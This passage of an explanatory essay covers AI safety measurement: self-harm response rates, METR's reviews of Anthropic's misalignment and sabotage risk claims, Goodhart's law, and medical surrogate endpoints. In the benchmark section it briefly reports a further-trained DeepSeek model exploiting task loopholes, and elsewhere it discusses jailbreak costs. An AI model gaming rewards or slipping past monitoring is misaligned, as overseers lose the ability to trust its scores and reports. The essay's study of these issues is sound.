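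OpenAI reported that its updated model and other new safeguards had reduced undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%. An undesired response is one that doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines, such as one that fails to direct someone to a crisis line. The company did not publish the rate of undesired responses, so the number of people still receiving them is unknown. The table shows what a 65% fall would mean at three hypothetical starting rates, assuming the number of people affected fell by the same percentage.

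| Share of the 1.35 million who get an undesired response before the change | People a week before | People a week after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135,000 | 47,000 |
| 1% | 13,500 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 470 |

At any of these rates, the improvement would spare many people a bad response each week, but many would still get one. If the number of people having such conversations later almost tripled, as many people would get a bad response each week as before the improvement.

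OpenAI's test results can't provide the missing rate, because OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Across more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate for real use. What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

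None of these figures measures how many people hurt themselves, or how many would have done so without the chatbot. The 0.15% refers to people who may be at risk, most of whom may have been so before they opened ChatGPT, and the 65% refers to what the model wrote. A poor response may have no effect on someone with a passing dark thought but do great damage to someone in an acute crisis, so deaths could fall by much more or much less than 65%. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants safety evaluations to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely. This is closer to measuring actual harm, but someone still has to predict how the response will affect the person reading it.

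Other people can also change the outcome. OpenAI already notifies parents of some safety concerns about their teenagers, and in February it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be told when the adult might need support. That contact could help even after the model had responded badly, if the system recognised the danger.

### Low risk because of limited ability

A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect even if its safeguards are poor. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mostly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment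 training.

The reviewers were much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument. They thought its report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

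It matters why a risk is low, because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose one developer's safeguards would prevent 50% of catastrophes and another's would prevent 99%. While their models are weak, the yearly chance of a catastrophe without safeguards is 0.01%, so neither developer is likely to have one. If more capable models raise that chance to 10%, the first developer's risk becomes 5% a year and the second's 0.1%. This difference would have been almost impossible to predict from their earlier years without a catastrophe.

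METR had used similar reasoning a year earlier, when it judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. The argument could still be made in July 2026, but it has to be made again for each new model, and new models are arriving faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the company's research, though by how much is hard to measure.

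The margin may already be narrow for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in this area. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its misalignment analysis, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

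The Active Site result has the same weakness. Novices failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, and developers are working hard to improve that advice.

### Where defences belong

If so much depends on people, materials and targets, it may be a mistake to look for safety in the model at all, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. A company's marketing department and a criminal might both request a persuasive email to the company's employees, and the text could be identical. The harm comes from the link that the criminal adds later. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for ordinary work, but one that granted them could help with fraud.

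Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of the model, where more context is available. For example, an email provider can check where a link leads and how many people received the same message. These checks work whether the text was written by a human, a model with safeguards or a model without them, which is a considerable advantage when blocked users can turn to other models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to measure how much risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow, and to use red-teaming chiefly as an early warning for the people who run these defences.

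The argument is strong for phishing and much other cybercrime, where defenders see many attacks, can repair most of the damage and learn from each failure. It is weaker where the output is the harm. An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse is harmful as soon as it exists, so a filter in the image generator is the last chance to prevent that harm. A cruel reply to someone in crisis reaches that person directly, and often nobody else knows about the conversation.

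Critics of the downstream approach worry most about harms that spread faster than anyone can respond. If ten people had a new disease and cases doubled every five days, there would be about ten million cases after 100 days unless something slowed the spread. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would come too late for many of those infected. Even an unreliable safeguard on the model could be worth having against such a harm, because hospitals would not have to deal with the attempts it prevented.

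Safeguards outside the AI system can still act before an attack. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the research organisation RAND's proposal for several layers of protection against AI-assisted biological weapons, since RAND believes no single safeguard can stop every attempt. The layers include restricting access to AI, screening orders for the materials a weapon would need, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. Order screening happens outside the AI system but before anyone has made a weapon, and it would also stop a person who used no AI. It does not help against someone who already has the materials or finds a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

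Safeguards on models can be worthwhile even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly argue, a model's safety can't be judged from the model alone. Their value depends on how much harm downstream defences can prevent in time. Email filters already exist and improve with each malicious campaign, but defences against an engineered pandemic would have to work the first time. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, but that there is still time to build these defences.

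## How coverage measures change when they become targets

A coverage figure can track safety well until a law or rating depends on it. Companies then have a reason to raise the figure itself, and some ways of raising it don't reduce harm. Vaccination programmes, hospitals and banks have worked under similar targets for years, and their experience gives some idea of how much a target distorts a measure and how much good the target can still do.

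### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

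The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger, since a relationship can weaken considerably before the measure becomes useless.

Even the original evidence has other explanations. The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. The banks had also picked the measures with the best records, which are usually partly luck, so some decline was likely even without a target.

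Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. A government that announced a coverage target for AI companies would face the same temptation.

The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples include American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers delayed recording a complaint until they had solved the case. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, and this practice corrupted the justice system as well as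 the statistic.

### Three ways a target weakens a measure

The simplest problem is that developers shift their effort to whatever is counted. A developer with a coverage target may extend a weak filter to more products when improving the filter would have done more good. The coverage figure is accurate, but high coverage is no longer a sign of the careful work that used to accompany it.

People can also falsify the count by lying or by stretching a definition. A developer might count a conversation as monitored because the system stored it, even though no person or program checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this metric manipulation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

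The third problem, selection, needs no change in anyone's behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it with a very simple model, in which a measure *M* is the sum of the true goal *G* and an error ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ

Anyone who picks the highest scorers picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If *G* and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σ²_G and σ²_ξ, and the error averages zero, then a company that scores *d* points above average is expected to be better than average by only:

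*d* · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ)

When the two variances are equal, a company 20 points above average in its score is expected to be 10 points above average in quality. The score exaggerates the difference, but a higher score still predicts higher quality.

That can change if a few errors are enormous. When the error has a thicker-tailed power-law distribution than the goal, meaning that extreme values are more common, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clinics treat 90% of their patients correctly and the other 900 treat 50% correctly. Two of the better clinics and 18 of the worse ones report 100%, and the rest report honestly. A regulator that rewarded only the 20 highest-ranked clinics would reward clinics that treat an average of 54% of patients correctly, while every clinic that reports 90% achieves it.

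None of these problems can be diagnosed from the measure alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, points out that proving a proxy has diverged from its target requires an independent measurement of the target. If both measurements use the same test questions or the same AI grader, they can share errors and agree even when both are wrong. Disagreement doesn't prove that the proxy has diverged, because the second measurement may be the faulty one.

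### Rewarding one task among several

Economists have worked out when rewarding the easily measured part of a job is a mistake. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

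In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a builder who divides effort between a task nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and a measurable one, such as finishing on time. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on total effort, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder puts no effort into the unmeasured task. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain point without extra pay.

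If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, the builder earns money only for time spent on punctuality. The builder therefore spends all their time on punctuality and none on detail, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

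The result is less extreme when the two kinds of effort are not perfect substitutes. If the measure is perfectly accurate and both tasks get some effort, the best reward per unit of the measured task is:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.8, the best reward is 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher. This could happen in AI if extending a monitor to more products gave its developers the data they needed to improve it.

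The argument for a fixed wage also relies on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus. That is plausible for many builders and teachers, but a company under commercial pressure might do very little safety work unless required to.

### An example with ten units of effort

Suppose a developer divides ten units of effort between coverage and effectiveness, and each equals the units it receives divided by ten. The share of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops is coverage times effectiveness.

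| Units spent on coverage | Coverage | Effectiveness | Harmful attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

An even split stops the most attempts, with a product of 0.25. If a regulator then sets a target of 90% coverage, the product falls to 0.09. Reported coverage rises by 40 percentage points, but the safeguard stops 64% fewer attempts.

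Targets can also help. In the same table, a developer that had spent one unit on coverage and nine on effectiveness would go from stopping 9% of attempts to stopping 25% if a regulator required 50% coverage. A target can also make a company work harder overall. If the 90% target led the developer to spend about 11.8 units instead of ten, with the extra going to effectiveness, it would stop as many attempts as it did before the target. And where effectiveness is fixed, as it nearly is for a measles dose, a coverage target doesn't draw effort away from improving it.

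### Payments for vaccinated children

From 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi offered poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It relied on the countries' own reports of how many children they had vaccinated. *Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation and the Impact of Global Initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with independent household surveys of vaccination.

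| 51 countries that received payments, up to 2006 | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million) |
| Payments | $290 million (paid) | $150 million (due at $20 a child) |

Officials reported nearly twice as many additional vaccinated children as the surveys supported, so Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child in the survey estimates. Lim and colleagues also found that the gap between reported and surveyed coverage widened with the payments, which is better evidence of the payments' influence than the gap alone. Countries had also over-reported during a worldwide vaccination campaign in the 1980s, before Gavi existed, so a prominent target can distort a count even when no money depends on it.

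Some of the excess may not have been fraud. A clinic can overstate coverage if it counts doses given to children from outside its area or if the official estimate of the local child population is too low. Surveys also have errors, especially when a parent has lost the vaccination card and has to answer from memory.

Millions more children did get vaccinated, though the survey total can't show how many would have been vaccinated without the payments. The programme may well have been worthwhile at $39 a child, but anyone who used the official figures to estimate how many lives it saved would have been wrong by a factor of almost two.

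### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s, the British government gave every hospital and ambulance service in England a public rating from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected evidence of the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some places, a suspiciously large number of recorded response times fell just under the limit, and an official inspection found that about a third of services had "corrected" some times. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, much more than differences in local health could plausibly explain.

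Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit, and some brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance. Hospitals also moved effort away from unmeasured work. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost some or all of their vision over two years.

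Yet waits did fall. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more patients came. These are the hospitals' own figures, so they may overstate the improvement. Bevan and Hood cite a patient survey from 2004–05 in which 77% said they had spent less than four hours in the department, compared with an official figure of 96%. Patients may misremember, or count from a different starting time, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

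The evidence is stronger for planned operations. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which didn't have the same targets and penalties. They found that the targets shortened waits in England without any apparent decline in other aspects of care. Declines like the one at the eye hospital could be serious locally, but they were apparently too small to appear in the national data.

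Unlike most AI coverage targets, England's hospital waiting-time targets measured something patients themselves want. Even a hospital that cared only about its rating had to give many patients a real benefit by shortening their waits.

### Money-laundering rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, grades coverage and results separately. Its assessors rate technical compliance by checking a country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations. They also rate effectiveness, or how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes. A poor assessment can put a country on a public "grey list", which tends to make banks and investors more cautious about dealing with it.

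According to the FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. However, 97% of the 120 countries assessed were rated low or moderate for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

The figures show that a country can adopt nearly everything on the list while its banks still do a poor job of stopping launderers. The 97% refers to one especially weak outcome, so the difference between the figures overstates the general gap. The figures also don't establish that the pressure to pass laws caused poor enforcement, because new laws take years to have an effect and no comparable effectiveness ratings exist from before the pressure began. A new round of assessments that began in 2024 puts more weight on effectiveness.

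Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the whole anti-money laundering system has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance costs businesses more than 100 times what authorities recover from criminals. Pol has also argued that the FATF's effectiveness ratings mostly reward activity, such as investigations, rather than reductions in crime.

Recovered money is itself a poor proxy because it leaves out criminals whom police caught with the help of bank records, and people who chose not to commit a crime because the proceeds would be hard to spend. If the rules deterred 5% of profitable crime, the benefit could be large while the recovery rate stayed at 0.1%. Estimates of total criminal income are also little more than educated guesses. These are good reasons not to treat 0.1% as the system's true effect, but they don't show that the effect is large.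 After decades of rising compliance, nobody has an independent measure of laundering good enough to settle the question. AI regulation could end up in the same position if governments require safeguards without paying for ways to measure harm.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single capability score calculated from common tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their paper *Safetywashing* reported that more capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. Vaccaro and colleagues cite the finding as one reason to measure uplift instead.

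A benchmark with such a correlation can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicine, its users are safer, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the score is weak evidence of how much the company's safeguards contributed. The correlation was far from universal in 2024. For example, more capable models generally looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

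Later evidence doesn't settle whether the pattern still holds. Ulurmak and Kurban gathered public scores for ten newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resisting attackers who get 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. In their published table, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.23, but with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is −0.47 to 0.75. Eight of the ten scores for resisting repeated attacks are indirect estimates, and the underlying tests differ. The narrow range of capability scores would also make a real relationship hard to detect.

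FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models is more informative because it used the same attacks on all of them. Jailbreak costs ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, which suggests that resistance to attack depends heavily on how much work a developer puts into safeguards, though four models are too few to establish a correlation.

A company can also look safer by choosing which test to report. In Ulurmak and Kurban's table, GPT-5.3 scores 0.95 for resisting a single attempt and 0.40 for resisting 100 attempts. Both figures could be accurate, but only the lower one is relevant to a persistent attacker.

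With AI, the system under test can exploit the measure too. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of DeepSeek-V3 and a version that DeepSeek had trained further with reinforcement learning. The original exploited loopholes in 0.6% of the study's tasks, and the further-trained version did so in 13.9%. The study covered one model family and one set of tasks, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that using a safety score as a training reward is risky, because the training may teach the model to get the score in unintended ways.

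The company Scale AI suspected that some models had seen the questions in a popular school mathematics test, so it wrote a new test of matching style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, while several leading models did about as well as before. Researchers could check a safety benchmark in the same way. If a model refuses 99% of the published harmful requests but only 80% of new ones of the same kind, it has probably learned to refuse the benchmark's requests more than harmful requests in general. Matching rates would be evidence against this, although the new requests would still miss any type of harm that the old ones missed.

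### Making a target harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses ways to limit these problems, including secrecy, randomisation, using several measures, and choosing the measure after the work is done. Each makes gaming harder but usually reduces simplicity, speed, fairness or trust. The table compares four remedies as they might apply to AI safeguards.

| Remedy | What it is good at catching | What it can miss |
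|---|---|---|
| Audit of records | Reports that don't match a company's own logs | Logs that are wrong, and safeguards that don't work |
| Random checks of live traffic | Inflated coverage | Traffic outside the system from which the auditor samples |
| Several measures | Effort moving from one measured task to another | Anything that still has no measure |
| Undisclosed tests | Training or preparing for known questions | Harms that the test's designers didn't consider |

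Gavi required countries to pass an audit that traced their reported doses back to clinic records, but such an audit can't detect errors in the records themselves. Household surveys could detect these errors because they started with the children rather than the clinic records.

A small random sample can be enough to check a coverage claim. Suppose a developer claims 95% coverage and an auditor picks 200 conversations at random. If the claim is true, about ten of them will have bypassed the safeguard. If real coverage is 85%, about 30 will have, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor has to draw the sample from all traffic, because the monitoring system's own logs contain only covered conversations and would always show 100% coverage.

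Whether checks deter false reports depends on both the penalty and the chance of being caught. At California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a 10% chance of detection means an expected fine of $100,000. That is trivial for a company whose next model will earn billions, although the company might care more about the publicity.

Replacing one measure with another may only change how people game the measure. Soviet planners who judged nail factories by weight got the largest nails, and those who judged them by number got the smallest. Setting both targets makes gaming harder. In the ten-unit example, a regulator could require both 90% coverage and 50% effectiveness. The safeguard would then stop 45% of harmful attempts, but the developer would need 14 units of effort. The regulator would also need a trustworthy way to measure effectiveness, and blocked users could still turn to other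 models, which neither target measures.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for companies to prepare for them, but Manheim warns that secrecy can undermine trust and look unfair to those being judged. It also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Changing the questions regularly limits leaks but makes it hard to tell whether a better score means a safer model or an easier test. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of questions, for comparison over time, with new ones that companies haven't seen. A regulator could also let companies know the standard by publishing the categories of harm and the passing score, while keeping the prompts secret.

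Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" before adopting any of these. In pre-gaming, the designers of a measure imagine how they would cheat on it. For a traffic-coverage target, they would probably soon think of adding harmless traffic, running the cheapest possible filter and moving risky work to systems the definition doesn't cover. They could then close some of these gaps before a company found them.

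Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong rewards only for the first. An AI company could pay one team to extend its safeguards to every product and give a separate team a fixed budget to find out whether the safeguards work. The second team's funding should not depend on the coverage figure or on how few problems the team finds.

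## How medicine tests whether a stand-in measure is valid

In medical trials, researchers sometimes measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as cholesterol, in place of an outcome that patients feel or die from, such as a heart attack. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, because a drug can change a blood test within weeks while its effect on survival may take years to appear. But a measurement can predict death well and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment prevents it. Heart doctors learned this from a trial that went badly wrong in 1989, and statisticians have developed ways to test a surrogate before anyone relies on it.

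### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that these irregular beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. Suppression of the beats was thus a surrogate for survival, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it saved lives. Researchers selected patients in whom one of three drugs suppressed the beats, then randomly gave each patient either that drug or a placebo.

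In 1989 the researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
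| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs therefore increased the very deaths from irregular heart rhythms that doctors had prescribed them to prevent. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found this especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after one year, compared with 95% on placebo.

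Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs killed people. They also found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. When a patient died, the doctor could reasonably have blamed the original heart disease, so revealing the harm required a comparison with a placebo group.

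Irregular beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how weak a patient's heart was. But a comparison between patients with many irregular beats and patients with few can't show what happens when a drug reduces a patient's irregular beats. The beats may be a sign of damage that the drug does not repair, and the drug may affect the heart in other ways.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in the same year, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

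To make this definition usable, Prentice gives two conditions. Let *x* be the treatment a patient receives and *S* the patient's record on the surrogate up to time *t*. Let λ be the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at that time among patients who have not yet had it. The conditions are:

λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*)

λ(*t*; *S*) ≠ λ(*t*)

The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's record on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received does not further help predict the patient's risk. The inequality means that the surrogate must help predict that risk.

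A group's death rate is the average of the rates at each level of the surrogate, weighted by how many patients are at each level. If a treatment can't change the rate at any level, it can change the group's death rate only by moving patients between levels. So such a treatment can't change the death rate if it doesn't change the surrogate. Prentice also assumes that the effects of moving patients between levels don't exactly cancel out, so a treatment that does change the surrogate must change the death rate.

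The irregular beats met the inequality, because patients with fewer of them had a lower risk of death, but they did not meet the equation. If the equation had held, patients with the same record of irregular beats would have been equally likely to die with or without a drug. The drugs reduced the beats, so the drug group should have had fewer deaths. Its death rate was more than twice as high, so the drugs must have raised the risk for at least some patients, compared with untreated patients who had the same record.

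Few measures are likely to satisfy the equation, because the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. Tumour shrinkage fails this test if the cancer drug also has life-threatening side effects. Whether a surrogate is suitable also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when they compare two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare two cholesterol drugs, which act in another way.

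Prentice uses breast cancer screening to show how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. For the equation to hold, their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women with other breast cancers hardly ever die of them. It must also be narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death no longer depends on whether she was screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

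Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the criteria are difficult to verify. Researchers need data on both the surrogate and the outcome, and they have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after they account for the surrogate. A small trial may find no remaining effect because it has too few patients to detect one. Molenberghs et al. also note that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both the surrogate and the outcome have two possible values, such as alive or dead.

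Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate measures. In one large trial, a programme to reduce heart disease lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths. Even a surrogate that passes the test shows only whether a treatment has an effect, which is not enough to estimate how many lives it saves.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still leave patients worse off. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. In the hypothetical example below, a drug greatly increases the share of patients with few irregular heartbeats, but it also raises every patient's risk of death by four percentage points through some other effect on the heart.

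| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few irregular beats | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths among patients with few irregular beats | 4% | 8% |
| Deaths among patients with many irregular beats | 8% | 12% |
| Deaths among all patients | 7.2% | 8.8% |

Patients with few irregular beats do better in both groups, so checking the correlation within either group would not reveal the problem. If the drug only reduced irregular beats, it would cut deaths from 7.2% to 4.8%. But its added risk outweighs this benefit, so 16 more people die for every 1,000 treated.

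A surrogate can mislead even when a treatment's side effects don't outweigh its benefit. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it appeared to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment. They point out that surrogates predict a treatment's benefits but not its risks, while a count of deaths reflects both.

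### Trial-level validation

Another approach, *trial-level validation*, uses many trials to test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, by Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, distinguishes this from individual-level validation, which tests whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome. Irregular heartbeats did well as a surrogate at the individual level, which is why so many doctors trusted them.

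Suppose trial *i* finds that a treatment changes the surrogate by αᵢ and the outcome by βᵢ. Researchers plot one point for each trial and fit a line:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + εᵢ

Here γ₁ is the improvement in the outcome that goes with each unit of improvement in the surrogate, and εᵢ is the part of the effect on the outcome that the line does not predict. The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 if it has no predictive value.

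A middling *R*² is less useful than it sounds. Suppose drugs' effects on the outcome typically differ from their average by 10 percentage points. Predicting the average for every new drug will then typically be wrong by 10 points. A prediction based on the surrogate will still typically be wrong by about 7 points if *R*² is 0.5 (10 × √(1 − 0.5)), and by about 3 points if it is 0.9.

*R*² also doesn't measure the size of the benefit. It can be 1 even if a large gain on the surrogate goes with a tiny gain in survival, so researchers need the slope too. From the slope and the typical error, they can work out how much a drug has to improve the surrogate before a real benefit is likely. If the outcome improves by half a point for each point on the surrogate, with a typical error of 3 points, the drug has to improve the surrogate by about 12 points.

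The FDA has sometimes accepted a much smaller change in a stand-in measure than its own staff thought necessary. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a protein called dystrophin, and the drug Exondys 51 makes the body produce a shortened form of it. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought that dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. The agency approved the drug in 2016 after trials found levels below 1% of normal. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, published results from trials of two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients who took them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo.

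Trial-level validation is more practical than Prentice's equation because it allows for an imperfect surrogate and estimates how imperfect it is. Its main weakness is that it relies on past trials. A drug that works in a new way may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had, so the surrogate may predict its effect poorly even if *R*² was high for the earlier drugs.

### Strong and weak surrogates

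One of the best surrogates is viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that stops it multiplying acts on the process that would otherwise kill the patient. The drug could still have dangerous side effects, but there is much less doubt about its main benefit than there was with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. LDL cholesterol is also a well-supported surrogate, and the FDA accepts a reduction in it as grounds for ordinary approval of a drug to prevent heart disease.

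Surrogates for cancer survival are weaker. Trials often measure *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, or *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes these measures as weakly to moderately associated with how long or how well patients live. A tumour that stops growing for a few months may grow faster later, and a toxic drug can shorten a patient's life while it shrinks the tumour.

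The FDA relies heavily on such measures through *accelerated approval*, which it created in 1992 in response to the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while they waited for full trials. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

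In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use. More than five years later, the drug had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial for 20 of the approvals (43%) and had not for 19 (41%). The other 7 (15%) had no results yet.

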